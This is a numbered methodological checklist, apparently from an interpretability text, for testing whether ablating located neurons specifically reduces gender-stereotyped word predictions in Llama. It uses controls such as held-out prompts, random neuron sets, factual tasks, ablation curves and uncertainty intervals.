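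1. Use held-out prompts. The experimenter should choose the neurons on one set of prompts and measure their effect on another, with new professions and at least one new sentence template. This catches neurons that fit only the search prompts. New professions alone would not catch neurons that represent the template.

2. Remove random sets of the same size. The sets should match the located one in the types of units, their layers and, for neurons, their typical activations. This catches damage that would follow from removing any comparable part of the model. With 20 random sets, a located set that was no better than random would still have the largest effect about one time in 21.

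3. Add a factual control task. The same ablation should leave "she" after "sister" and unrelated facts almost unchanged. This catches neurons that produce gendered words for any reason. The experimenter should report the full probabilities of the expected, opposite and neutral words, because shares among the three hide any probability that goes to other words.

4. Try several replacement values. Zero, the mean and the activation from a matched prompt should all reduce the bias, even if the sizes differ. This catches effects that come from the inserted value instead of the missing information. In Llama, for example, the opposite gender's share on stereotyped prompts fell under zero ablation and rose under mean ablation.

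5. Plot a curve over the number of neurons removed. The experimenter should remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and measure stereotyped and factual prompts each time. This catches a favourable result that depends on where the experimenter stopped. Zeroing ten neurons in Llama lowered the expected word's share by 4.1 points on stereotyped prompts and 1.4 on factual ones, a ratio of about 3 to 1. With 50 neurons, the ratio was less than 2 to 1, so the larger ablation was less specific.

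6. Report uncertainty intervals. These catch differences that could come from the choice of prompts. If Llama chose the stereotyped word on 42 of 80 prompts, the rate is 52.5%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 63%. A claim of specificity needs an interval for the difference between the effects on stereotyped and factual prompts, because two separate intervals do not test that difference directly. The experimenter should also repeat the whole search on new samples of prompts, since an interval calculated for one fixed set of neurons leaves out the uncertainty about which neurons the search selects.
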